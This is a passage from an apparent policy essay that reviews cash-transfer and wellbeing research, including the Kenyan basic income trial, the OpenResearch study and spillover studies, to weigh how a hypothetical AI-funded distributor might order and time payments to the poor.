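The effect is also small. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Those incomes are about four doublings apart, so each doubling goes with a little over one point. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache. These figures compare different people, so part of the pattern may exist because happier or healthier people earn more.

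Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that Killingsworth and colleagues had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, the evidence that anyone's happiness leveled off was weak. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also titled *Income and emotional well-being*, found that a threshold between $175,000 and $250,000 fit the data best. Above it, happiness did not rise with income for either happy or unhappy people. Only about 9 percent of the sample reported incomes of $250,000 or more, so it is hard to say who is right.

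The dispute hardly affects who should benefit first, because D is far below all of these thresholds. It matters more for deciding who should pay. If Bennedsen is right and the relation is causal, taxing household income above $200,000 would barely reduce the daily happiness of AI's owners.

Among people with incomes below $100,000, the unhappiest seem to gain the most from extra money. The same proportional rise in income was associated with nearly twice as large a gain at the 5th percentile of happiness as at the 35th. Giving priority to the unhappy in this group might therefore also produce the most total happiness.

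However, the lowest income bracket in these data was around $15,000, nearly twice what C has, so evidence about people like A and B has to come from poorer countries.

### Cash in poor countries

Most cash experiments report effects on wellbeing in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 54 percent of it.

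*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Cash Transfers* (McGuire and Kaiser) pooled 45 studies covering 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. It found that cash transfers had a small positive effect on wellbeing and mental health after an average of two years. *Cash transfers* (2020), an earlier version of the review, put the effect at 0.10 standard deviations and estimated that it faded by about 0.02 a year. At that rate, it would take another five years to disappear.

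*Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) covers 72 programs in 34 countries and adjusts for how much each program paid. It estimates that $100 a month raises psychological wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations, or by 0.4 without three extreme results from a program in Zambia. These effects are large, but many programs paid only $20 or $30 a month, so the estimates for $100 are partly extrapolated.

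The gains also depended on whether the money was still coming. While payments continued, $100 a month raised reported wellbeing by 0.8 standard deviations, again excluding the Zambian results. After regular payments had ended, or after a one-time payment, the average effect on wellbeing was close to zero. Yet households whose payments had ended still consumed more and had more secure food supplies than those that were never paid.

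This decline is much faster than McGuire and Kaiser's review suggests. Their review also includes payments with conditions, such as sending children to school, and some of its programs may still have been paying people when they were surveyed. Individual trials of large one-time grants in East Africa have found wellbeing gains of 0.07 to 0.24 standard deviations, so an average near zero doesn't mean that one-time payments never help.

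### Cash in rich countries

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a three-year experiment that OpenResearch ran with two nonprofits in Texas and Illinois. A lottery assigned 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 to receive $1,000 a month, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment equaled about 40 percent of the average household's income at the start.

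In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and had better moods. By the second year, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Over the whole study, recipients' life satisfaction was 0.04 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true effect could easily be zero. *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), a companion paper, reports large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security.

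This may be consistent with the finding that happiness rises with income. Household income in the comparison group averaged about $48,200 during the study. Recipients' households earned less because people worked less, so the payments left them only about 17 percent better off. If doubling an income adds a little over one point out of 100, a 17 percent rise adds about 0.3 points, or 0.03 on a ten-point scale, which the study was too small to detect. Life satisfaction may respond to money more than daily mood does, but on this estimate the first-year gain is the surprising result, because it must have been several times larger than predicted for the study to detect it.

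Smaller payments in the United States have done no better. In *How effective is more money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave 5,243 Americans in poverty a single payment of either $2,000 or $500, or nothing. Recipients spent more, but surveys over the next 15 weeks found no improvement in their finances, psychological wellbeing or health. The researchers suggest that getting some money, but not enough, made people more aware of the needs they still couldn't meet.

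Baby's First Years gives low-income new mothers in four US cities either $333 or $20 a month for six years. According to Vivalt and colleagues, its evaluators found no effect on whether mothers worked. Early surveys showed no clear improvement in mothers' mental health either.

Results in Europe have been more encouraging. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and let them keep it if they found work. In a survey near the end, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for people outside the experiment. But fewer than a third of recipients answered, and an even smaller share of the comparison group did. The payment also largely replaced unemployment benefits of a similar size, so recipients mainly gained freedom from conditions and paperwork rather than extra money.

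In Germany's basic income pilot, just over 100 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They reported better mental health, a stronger sense of purpose and greater life satisfaction than a comparison group, and the gains lasted. However, the size of the effects is uncertain because there were so few recipients.

### Why did some gains fade?

One explanation is that people adapt to having more money and return to their earlier level of happiness. Vivalt's *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* considers this a strong candidate for the OpenResearch results but lists several others. Recipients may have been disappointed that the money didn't change their lives more. Some of what they tried with it went wrong, such as a move that cost more than expected. Fewer of them worked over time. Incomes were also rising in both groups, so the same $1,000 made less difference each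 year. The study also began during the pandemic, when cash may have been unusually helpful.

Vivalt and colleagues point out that if their study had ended after a year, they might have concluded that cash reliably improves wellbeing. Short experiments elsewhere could be misleading in the same way.

Adaptation can't be the whole explanation if the German gains lasted as long as the payments did. OpenResearch notes in its summary that cash alone can't fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or high housing costs. The German recipients had public health insurance and no children at home, so they faced fewer of those problems.

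Vivalt and colleagues also mention research finding lasting gains among lottery winners. Economists usually assume that winners save much of the money, whereas OpenResearch's recipients spent nearly all of theirs and ended with little or no extra wealth. Winners who save have some security for years, much more than a person who knows that the payments will stop after three years.

### The same gift in richer and poorer countries

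These programs differed in much more than their recipients' incomes. Romero (2021) found average effects of 0.115 standard deviations in poorer countries and 0.067 in high-income ones, partly because poorer countries had more programs of the kinds that work best. Those averages also don't adjust for payment size.

It is better to compare people who received the same amount. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) analyzes an experiment in which anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* describes surveys of the recipients and a comparison group over the next six months. Recipients in lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in higher-income countries, and people with incomes of $100,000 or more gained less than people with lower incomes.

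Three is far below the ratio of 80 between A and D, but the logarithm predicts a smaller ratio for a gift this large, because the last dollars do less good than the first. For example, it predicts that $10,000 would do three times as much good for someone with $14,000 a year as for someone with $50,000. For A, $10,000 would be 20 years' income, so this experiment is poor evidence about what the first $100 would do for someone that poor.

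The kinds of spending that made recipients happier also varied by country. According to UBC News' *Money buys happiness in different ways depending on where you live* (2025), paying off debts and securing a home brought more happiness in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, while gifts and services that saved time brought more in Canada, the United States and Britain.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, point out that nobody knows exactly how people turn their feelings into numbers, which is a problem for all of this research. If people are more reluctant to move from 8 to 9 than from 4 to 5, those who start out happy will report smaller gains even when their happiness rises just as much. Since richer people usually start higher on the scale, surveys could exaggerate how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as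 income rises.

### Wellbeing gained per $1,000

We can compare results from poor and rich countries by how many standard deviations $1,000 raises wellbeing for one year. For poor countries, we use Crosta and colleagues' figure of 0.4 standard deviations for $100 a month ($1,200 a year). For the United States, we use OpenResearch's result for life satisfaction, which had a standard deviation of 1.78 points. Its recipients got $950 a month ($11,400 a year) more than the comparison group.

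| Step | Poor countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect (95 percent range) | 0.4 standard deviations (0.3 to 0.5) | −0.04 points out of 10 (−0.14 to 0.06) |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5) | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Extra money per year | $1,200 | $11,400 |
| Effect of $1,000 for one year | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.42) | −0.002 (−0.007 to 0.003) |

The best estimate for the United States is slightly below zero, so dividing the poor-country estimate by it would be meaningless. If we instead use the top of the American range as a generous guess, $1,000 does more than 100 times as much in poor countries. This ratio falls to about 90 after adjusting for inflation, because Crosta and colleagues use 2010 dollars, which bought about 30 percent more than dollars did during the OpenResearch study. It falls to about 70 if we also use the bottom of the poor-country range.

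Differences in prices between countries raise the ratio again. Crosta and colleagues measure a dollar by what it would buy in the United States. Where goods cost half as much, $1,000 sent from the United States buys twice as much, so the ratio per dollar sent would double.

The ranges in the table reflect only statistical error. The calculation also assumes that the poor-country effect held steady throughout the year, and it compares a mix of psychological measures with a single question about life satisfaction. The payments were very different in size, and the first $100 a month in Texas may have done more good than the last $100. The calculation also leaves out any effect on neighbors who received nothing. Given Dwyer and Dunn's ratio of three, a distributor could be fairly confident that a dollar does more good in a poor country, but would be unsure whether it does three times as much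 good or a hundred times as much.

### What the ratio means for each principle

For a utilitarian, the ratio sets the highest delivery cost worth paying. If a dollar does 70 times as much good in a poor country, people there come first as long as getting $1 to them costs less than $70. If it does three times as much, the limit is $3. Getting $1 to A costs $2, so A comes before D in both cases. Under the priority principle, the limit is higher.

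The case for putting A ahead of B is less secure. None of these experiments compares someone who has $500 with someone who has $2,000, but Crosta and colleagues found strikingly similar effects of cash in the poorer and less poor countries in their sample. This is weak evidence against the logarithm, because national averages hide large differences between households. Still, it bears on the choice where utilitarianism and the priority principle came closest to disagreeing. If a dollar did equal good for A and B, the cost of reaching A would lead a utilitarian to start with B. The priority principle could still put A first, but only by giving A's gain more than twice the weight of B's.

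To apply leximin, an AI doesn't need a ratio, but it must identify the worst-off person, who may not be the poorest. If well-being is measured by daily happiness, that person might have severe depression and an income of $150,000, and more money would probably do little for them. The AI would then have to start by offering them treatment or company instead of cash.

Supporters of sufficiency won't find an obvious minimum in the happiness data. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, there is no income at which people suddenly have enough, and Kahneman and Deaton's threshold of $75,000 is nearly twice what even D has. Bringing all four people up to $100,000 would cost $449,000, which the AI couldn't afford until year 9. That is a reason to base an early minimum on needs or capabilities rather than contentment.

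The ratio shows how much good is lost by giving everyone an equal share, since each dollar that goes to D could have done several times as much good for someone poorer. If the goal is equal *happiness* instead, equalizing incomes would leave nearly all of the inequality in place. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income in Killingsworth and colleagues' data was only 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in happiness.

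### What wellbeing surveys leave out

Surveys of parents' wellbeing can miss what a payment does for their children. Crosta and colleagues found that cash made children taller for their age and more likely to be enrolled in school, and those benefits could last long after the parents had stopped feeling any better. Surveys also can't measure the benefit of saving a life, because a person who would have died without the money has no score to compare. Both omissions probably lead us to understate the case for serving the poorest first.

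In the United States, people who received cash from OpenResearch used more hospital and emergency care and spent about $20 more a month on medical care, but their physical health didn't measurably improve during the study. Some of that care may improve their health later.

People may also value things that don't raise their reported happiness. People who received OpenResearch's payments worked one to two hours less a week and mostly used the time for leisure. Vivalt observes that nobody turned the money down. If a good life means getting more of what you prefer, the payments helped even in the years when the surveys showed no benefit.

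Security is harder to judge from these trials because the payments were temporary. A guaranteed income for life might let people leave a bad job or plan for children in a way that three years of payments would not. It might also prevent worry about the payments ending, which Vivalt suggests could explain why recipients' wellbeing was gradually falling near the end.

These experiments also leave out the loss of meaningful work. The people who worked less in them could usually have kept working, and most people around them still had jobs. Someone who lost their job to an AI would receive the money in place of wages, but would also lose a daily routine, colleagues and perhaps a sense of being useful. For a person like D, those losses could easily outweigh the benefit of another $1,000.

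## Is one large payment now better than small payments over years?

Cash seems to improve wellbeing mainly while payments are still arriving, which is a reason to pay people a little every month for a long time. But someone who receives $20 a month may never have enough at once to open a shop or buy a cow. With large payments, however, a fixed budget reaches fewer people at a time, and the rest wait longer.

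### The Kenyan basic income experiment

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report the first results of an experiment in 295 villages in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly made the payments. In 44 villages it promised every adult about $22.50 a month for 12 years. In 80 villages every adult got the same monthly amount for two years, and in 71 every adult got about $500 at once, split into two installments because of limits on mobile payments. The other 100 villages got nothing. The researchers assigned the villages to these groups at random. (Two of the five economists are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

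The first full survey ran from October 2019 to January 2020, when all the paid groups had received about the same amount. The lump-sum villages would receive no more money, the two-year villages had a few months of payments left, and the 12-year villages had another decade of payments left.

The table shows how each paid group differed from the unpaid villages. An asterisk marks a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

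| Outcome | Unpaid villages | 12-year promise | Two years of payments | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprises per village | 73 | +14%* | +5% | +20%* |
| Net revenue of enterprises | – | +52%* | +27% | +65%* |
| Household consumption | – | +5% | +8%* | +7% |
| Household income, without the payments | – | +20% | +27% | +51%* |
| Hours worked per household | 2,752 a year | +2% | +4% | +3% |
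| Years of schooling | 7.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Children scoring at least 250 in the primary leaving exam | 57% | +4 points | 0 points | +8 points* |
| People at risk of depression | 47% | −8 points* | −7 points* | −4 points* |

There was no sign that the payments made people work less. Households in the 12-year villages spent about 100 fewer hours a year working for wages and nearly 100 more running businesses outside farming, mostly shops. The number of households in the lump-sum villages rose by 13 percent, so part of the growth there came from newcomers. But the income figures come from households that lived there before the payments began, and those households also did well.

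The experiment was too small to detect modest differences between the paid groups. The lump sum still clearly beat the two-year payments on the number of enterprises, total revenue and exam results, but it did reliably less for depression than the 12-year promise. Chance could explain all the differences in consumption and hours worked, as well as the lump sum's lead over the 12-year promise in enterprises and net revenue.

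### Why a lump sum starts more businesses

Some investments, such as a sewing machine or the shelves and stock needed to open a shop, earn nothing until they are bought in full. People who can easily borrow or save can turn small payments into large purchases, but in these villages only 13 percent of households had a bank account, and the average household owed less than it consumed in a month.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated household that has $1,432 in wealth and earns $210 a month, measured in US purchasing power. It can't borrow, its savings lose at least 5 percent of their value every month, and it could open a business for $2,900. If it receives a $3,000 lump sum, it opens the business immediately. If it expects monthly payments for years, it saves up and opens the business later. If the payments will soon end, it never tries, because by the time it had saved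 enough there would be little money left to put into the business. When opening the business costs only $1,450, the household opens it immediately under all three plans.

The model fits the pattern in the table, but other models might too. The best evidence that people were trying to build up larger sums comes from savings clubs, whose members pool their money every month and take turns getting the whole pot (KNPR 2023). People with the 12-year promise put far more into these clubs than people in the other two paid groups. But the figures come from a phone survey in late 2022 that covered the previous three years, and for most of that time only the 12-year group was still receiving money.

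The lump sum may have relieved depression less because recipients had risked the money on businesses and had nothing to fall back on. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that the other groups had received a payment within the past month, while the lump sum had arrived almost two years earlier. All three groups rated their lives about 0.2 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than people in unpaid villages did, so the lump sum doesn't seem to have left people less happy overall.

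### What is a promise worth before anyone pays it?

According to the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, the 12-year and two-year groups differed only in the future payments they expected. At the time of the survey, the 12-year villages had gained about ten enterprises each and the two-year villages about three. If the difference is real, it came from people expecting payments they had not yet received.

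This could happen because people who know they will be able to eat next year can take more risks with what they have now. They can also commit to saving for something large, and they may open a shop because they expect their neighbors to have money to spend for the next decade. Borrowing against the future payments doesn't seem to explain much of this, since households promised 12 years of payments borrowed no more than households that received none.

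But even if the promise had no effect, differences this large would appear about one time in eight for the number of enterprises and one time in three for net revenue. It is therefore plausible that a promise has value, but this is much less certain than the lump sum's advantage over two years of small payments.

The 12-year payments also cost about four times as much as the lump sum, since they were worth about $2,080 per adult at the start at the 8 percent discount rate the researchers used. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Andrew Zeitlin, an economist not involved in the study, was impressed that the lump sum had more impact than a much bigger eventual payout. The comparison will be fairer once the 12-year villages have received the rest of their money.

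The promise of continued payments may have been worth most in a crisis. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that payments reduced hunger and improved mental wellbeing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the long-term payments had the most durable effects. This is unsurprising, because the two-year payments were ending just as the pandemic began. But it shows a weakness of paying everything at once, since a distributor can't know in advance when people will need help most.

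### Do the gains from a lump sum last?

An earlier Kenyan trial, by Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro, gave poor households the equivalent of $404 in US purchasing power, either at once or in nine monthly installments. Households paid monthly had more secure food supplies, while those paid at once owned about $92 more in assets. Neither difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Psychological wellbeing was about the same in both groups, so a lump sum doesn't always do less for mental health.

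Three years later, households that had received either kind of payment spent about $47 more a month than neighbors who received nothing. The Center for Global Development's *Cash Transfers Cure Poverty. Side-Effects Vary. Symptoms May Return When Treatment Stops* (2018) explains why economists disagreed about this result. The gain was only about $18 a month compared with villages where nobody received money, but the researchers had chosen households differently in those villages.

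Other one-time grants have had mixed results. According to the Center for Global Development, grants to small businesses in Sri Lanka still raised men's profits five years later but had almost no effect on women's. It also describes grants to women in Nairobi whose benefits disappeared within two years. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan program whose gains lasted four years but had largely faded by the ninth, when people who had received nothing had caught up. In the twelfth year, during the pandemic, men who had received the grant were ahead again. GiveDirectly also reports that recipients of its $1,000 grants in Kenya were spending about 12 percent more up to seven years later, and it expects ten-year results within the next year. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) found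 that the same grants had some lasting effects on the number and size of local enterprises.

A lump sum's advantage over monthly payments may not last as long as the gains from the cash. In their review of cash programs, Crosta and colleagues found that people invest more of a lump sum and consume more of a monthly payment, but that the effects look similar once the monthly payments have ended. People apparently save some of the small payments, in which case the lump sum's main advantage is that its benefits come sooner.

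### What do recipients choose?

When people can choose, very few want monthly payments. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2026), in *Structuring cash transfers*, asked 513 poor households in Kenya how they would like to receive about $1,000 from GiveDirectly. About 36 percent wanted one payment, 63 percent wanted two, and only 0.4 percent wanted twelve monthly installments. A later GiveDirectly survey in Kenya, Malawi and Liberia found that 60 to 80 percent of people in each country wanted at most two payments. GiveDirectly (2023) quotes a person in Malawi who chose two because getting a lot of money at once is confusing and a break would allow time to plan.

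None of these people could choose a guaranteed income for 12 years, so their answers show how they would divide a fixed sum, but not whether they would give up long-term security to get it.

In the Kenyan study, 27 percent of recipients asked for a delay, some to plan their spending and others to receive the money at a better point in the farming year. Payments that began toward the middle of the year did raise later incomes more. But willingness to wait also depended on how much cash people had when they were deciding. Everyone first received a test payment of $35, and those who got it about four days before choosing were 14 percentage points more likely to ask for a delay than those who got it about four weeks before.

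A distributor that wants to respect people's choices has a problem, because the people under the most pressure may choose the earliest payment date even when a later one would serve them better. A small payment before the decision could help. When Kansikas and colleagues asked again at the end of the study, recipients tended to wish they had chosen a significantly later date.

### When the money arrives near a birth

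For some needs, a delay of a few months can be fatal. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) examines a program in western Kenya in which GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in three installments over eight months. The study covered 653 villages, randomly assigned to receive money or not, and recorded more than 100,000 births. Among recipients' children born during the program, deaths before age one fell by 48 percent, or about 20 per 1,000 births.

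Nearly all the benefit went to families who received money around the time of a birth. When the eight months of payments included the month of birth, infant deaths fell by about 40 per 1,000 births. When the last payment came between four and twelve months before the birth, Walker and colleagues found essentially no reduction, even though some of those women were already pregnant when the money arrived. Because the payments were spread over eight months, it is hard to say which installment mattered most, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

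Women used the money to rest and to get better care. Those in the last three months of pregnancy or the first three months after a birth worked 24 fewer hours a week than similar women without payments, a drop of about half. Hospital births rose by 45 percent, and deaths from maternal and newborn causes, such as premature birth, fell by 75 percent. Better-off families might have saved the money until they needed it, but these households spent most of it quickly. Because saving is hard for them, a lump sum is very useful for opening a shop but nearly useless for a birth several months later.

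A monthly income avoids this problem because some money always arrives near the birth. Two adults in the basic income villages together received about $113 a month in US purchasing power, while giving birth in a facility with a physician cost families an average of about $60. The payments could have covered the hospital bill, but probably not both the bill and several months of a mother's lost work. A distributor could instead pay a larger sum in the last three months of pregnancy. Walker and colleagues calculate that grants aimed at this period would prevent deaths about as cheaply as several health programs that the World Health Organization recommends, even without counting the grants' other benefits.

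Deaths fell most in households with the smallest predicted gains in consumption a year and a half later, which suggests that families had to choose between investing in a business and protecting a mother and child. An AI that judged payments by how much they raised later incomes would count some of their most valuable uses as failures.

### One village at a time, or everyone at once?

Suppose a distributor can afford to give every adult in 24 villages of equal size $22.50 a month for two years. It could instead serve one village each month, giving every adult there $540 at once. Everyone receives the same total, but under the second plan the average village waits nearly a year and the last waits 23 months.

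The Kenyan results suggest that serving villages in turn would create more businesses. Savings clubs are also evidence for this approach. Their members pool the small payments they all receive at the same time into large payments that each member receives in turn. People with very little money accept a late place in that order when they trust the others to keep paying. But club members choose to wait, and villagers on a distributor's schedule would not have that choice.

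The experiment didn't test the effect of waiting, because GiveDirectly paid all the lump-sum villages within about the same six months. A family in the last village might go hungry for most of two years while families elsewhere opened shops, and any child born there in the first year would miss the protection that cash around a birth provides. So there is a good case for combining the plans, with a small monthly payment to everyone and large payments to villages in turn. Pregnant women could receive their large payment early wherever they lived. Few households expect a birth in any given three months, so this would hardly delay anyone else.

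A guarantee could also make the wait more useful. If the last village knew the date and amount of its payment, people there could look for land or learn a trade in the meantime. But every village with a 12-year promise was also receiving money each month, so the experiment can't show what a promise does for people who receive nothing until it comes due. The promise also came from a charity that had already paid on schedule for more than a year. People would have less reason to take risks on the word of an AI company that might change its plans or go bankrupt.

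GiveDirectly is now concentrating payments in particular places on a larger scale. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Peter Knight, 2026) reports that it is giving about $700, roughly a year's economic output per person, to each of as many as 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi. Residents of one village have bought the area's first refrigerator, to sell chilled water, and opened a small cinema. If GiveDirectly had spread the same money over ten times as many people, each would have received about $70, and probably no one would have bought the refrigerator. These are anecdotes, however, and the report doesn't compare the village with one that received nothing.

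### Richer countries and larger sums

The case for lump sums is probably weaker in rich countries, where most people can save safely and many can borrow. The American trials in the previous section don't show whether this is true, because none of them compared a lump sum with smaller payments adding up to the same total. Some poor Americans also can't borrow cheaply, and a car to get to work or a deposit on an apartment is hard to pay for in small amounts.

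Timing may matter in rich countries too. *Right on Time* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, draws on more than 250 guaranteed income pilots in the United States to argue that cash helps families through life transitions. But cash around a birth can't save nearly as many infants where few die to begin with. Walker and colleagues note that the reduction they found would bring infant deaths down to about the level in industrialized countries.

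Fast growth would make the form of payment less important. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulation, doubling the payments let every household open the $2,900 business, including the one whose payments would soon end. If a distributor started at $22.50 a month and doubled the payment every year, after five years it would pay $720 a month, more than the whole Kenyan lump sum. The choice between lump sums and monthly payments therefore matters most in the first few years, and to people as poor as A.

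AI might also reduce what a lump sum can earn. Much of the growth in the Kenyan villages came from small shops, which could lose customers if automated suppliers delivered the same goods more cheaply. People would then gain less from starting a business and have more reason to want a guaranteed income.

The main risk of a very large single payment is that people lose it. Someone who puts it all into a business that fails has nothing left, but with monthly payments they would get more money within weeks. Shares in AI firms could offer some of the advantages of both, since they pay dividends for years and owners could sell some to buy a house. But if owners could sell all their shares on the first day, the shares would amount to a lump sum, and people who urgently needed cash would probably sell first.

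## Does paying some people first harm those who wait?

The example of A, B, C and D assumes that paying one person doesn't affect the other three. In a real village it might, and economists call such effects spillovers. People still waiting may feel poorer as their neighbors get richer. They may also pay more for food if recipients' spending raises prices. But some of that spending may reach them as sales or wages, which would make the wait easier.

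### Watching neighbors get richer

The most direct evidence of harm comes from Malawi. Baird, de Hoop and Özler (2011), in *Income Shocks and Adolescent Mental Health*, studied a two-year program that paid the families of teenage girls $5 to $15 a month. In some areas the payments were unconditional, and in others the girls had to attend school. A lottery chose the areas, and within most of them another lottery chose which schoolgirls would take part. The researchers asked the girls 12 questions about problems such as worry and lost sleep, and counted a girl as distressed if she reported at least three.

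About 37 percent of schoolgirls in areas without the program were distressed. Among girls whose families received unconditional payments, the rate was 14 percentage points lower. Among schoolgirls who received nothing but lived in program areas, with or without conditions on the payments, the rate was 6.6 points higher than in areas without the program. It was 10.1 points higher for those who didn't live with a recipient. Those who did live with one seemed to benefit, but there were only 71 of them, so this could be chance. All of these effects faded soon after the payments stopped (Baird et al., 2013).

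If paying a girl lowers her risk of distress by 14 points and leaving her out raises it by 6.6, a program must pay at least 32 percent of the girls to lower average distress. For payments that required school attendance, which lowered distress by only about 6 points, the share rises to 52 percent. These estimates assume that the harm to each girl left out doesn't depend on how many others receive money, which nobody has shown. They also count only distress, and the payments had other benefits.

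In Kenya, the trial by Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro also used a lottery to choose among poor households in the same village, and gave some winners more than others. With James Reisinger, they later examined how the amount a village received affected people who got nothing. Berk Özler, a researcher on the Malawi study, reports in the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing* that the more their neighbors received, the less satisfied these people were with their lives. Their consumption and assets also fell, though most of these effects disappeared over time.

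Özler points out that non-recipients lost more than recipients gained. Comparing all the poor households in paid villages with those in unpaid villages would therefore probably have shown no benefit. But the harm was mainly to life satisfaction. On an index that combined several measures of wellbeing, non-recipients did only slightly worse, and the difference could have been due to chance. Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas likewise report no psychological harm to non-recipients on average in this trial.

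### Why other studies find less harm

In *Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs*, Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg (2026) looked for patterns across experiments with cash and other transfers. They found psychological harm among households that had lost a lottery within their own village, concentrated among those who consumed the least. They found no such harm where an eligibility rule decided who received transfers. On average, non-recipients' consumption and assets hardly changed.

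Özler had suspected that the lottery was the problem. He imagined a university that hires two nearly identical professors and promotes one three years later without explanation. The other would wonder what he had done wrong. If the university had instead scored everyone by a published formula and he had just missed the cutoff, he might still be hurt, but he would know why he wasn't promoted.

Eligibility rules also leave out a different kind of person than waiting does. They mostly exclude people who are better off, who may not mind much when poorer neighbors receive help. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) found no meaningful spillovers on households that were ineligible for cash from GiveDirectly, but those households were wealthier than the recipients, and the test could have missed a modest effect. The result is therefore little evidence of how waiting affects people who are as poor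 as the recipients.

A trial in rural Pakistan left out equally poor people by lottery. Cerkez et al. (2024) followed 15,000 households for four years after some of the poor in each chosen village received $620 in cash or an asset worth the same. The recipients made large and lasting gains. The program also changed how other households perceived people's economic positions, but by much less than it changed the actual positions, so neighbors may not notice all the changes that economists can measure.

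People don't always resent a neighbor's good fortune. Ferrer-i-Carbonell reviews studies from Western countries, Latin America, China and Nepal in which people were less satisfied when those around them earned more. Research in Tanzania suggests the opposite, possibly because people feel empathy for their close neighbors. These findings are correlations, and a neighbor who earns more through work may provoke different feelings from one who wins a lottery.

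The studies also differ on how long the harm lasts. In Malawi and Kenya it faded, but Baseler and colleagues found that it emerged in the longer term. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that monthly payments leave little visible difference once they stop, while a large grant can give one family a metal roof that the family next door lacks.

The lottery result is awkward for a distributor, because a lottery is the fairest way to order people whose claims are equal. The distributor could largely avoid the problem by drawing lots among villages and then paying all the equally poor households in a village together. Özler reports that GiveDirectly had moved toward paying every eligible household in a village. He also suggests shrinking benefits gradually around a cutoff, so that someone just above it still gets something when a neighbor gets a great deal.

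### When recipients' spending raises prices

Paying some people first may harm those who wait by raising food prices, even if they don't resent their neighbors' gains. The World Bank's *In Fighting Poverty, Cash Transfer Programs Should Be Wary of Negative Spillovers* (2019) discusses this danger in Pantawid, a program that pays about four million poor households in the Philippines. Deon Filmer and colleagues used a randomized trial of the program to study families who didn't qualify for it. They found that the payments raised the prices of perishable, protein-rich foods such as eggs and fresh fish, especially where a large share of households were paid. More young children in non-recipient families were stunted, meaning too short for their age.

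This kind of harm can outlast the wait. An adult whose life satisfaction falls while only the neighbors have been paid may recover when the next payment goes out, but a child who eats badly in the first few years may never make up all the lost growth. The Philippine program also shows that an eligibility rule doesn't fully protect the people it leaves out. It may spare them the feeling of having lost a lottery, but they still buy food in the same market as the recipients.

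Cash transfers don't always raise prices much. In Mexico, Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran compared villages that a government program had randomly assigned to receive cash, trucked-in boxes of food worth about the same, or nothing. On average, cash barely raised food prices, while the boxes lowered them by about 4 percent. Both kinds of transfer give people more to spend, but the boxes also add to the local food supply. The effects were larger in less developed villages, which had weaker links to the outside economy and less competition among shops.

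So a distributor that starts with the most remote villages, where many of the poorest people live, may be starting where cash is most likely to raise prices. It could send some food along with the money, particularly food that spoils quickly and that local farmers can't soon produce more of. This would help families still waiting as well as those already paid.

### When recipients' spending helps their neighbors

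The strongest evidence that people can gain from a neighbor's payment comes from the GiveDirectly program in western Kenya that also reduced infant deaths. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines the program's effects on the local economy. In the peak year, its $1,000 payments totaled more than 15 percent of the receiving villages' yearly output.

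The researchers used two lotteries to measure effects that crossed village boundaries. They divided the study's 653 villages into groups and randomly chose the groups in which two thirds of the villages, rather than one third, would receive money. They then drew lots to pick the villages within each group. In each chosen village, GiveDirectly paid every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households. The researchers could then compare people who had received nothing but lived near different amounts of new money.

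About 18 months after the payments began, non-recipients were spending 13 percent more than they would have without the program, roughly the same increase as for recipients. Most of the non-recipients' extra income came from wages, because local businesses had more customers and paid out more to workers. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when payments peaked.

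Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50. Economists call this ratio a multiplier. It can exceed one because a shopkeeper who sells a recipient some iron sheets spends part of the proceeds at other local businesses, whose owners do the same. The researchers estimate that people spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on goods and services produced locally. If everyone did this, the first dollar would add 76 cents to local output, then 58 cents, then 44 cents, and so on:

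0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

The first six rounds add up to about $2.56, so an estimate of $2.50 over a little more than two years is plausible. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as low as about $1.30. A separate calculation from people's incomes gave $2.30.

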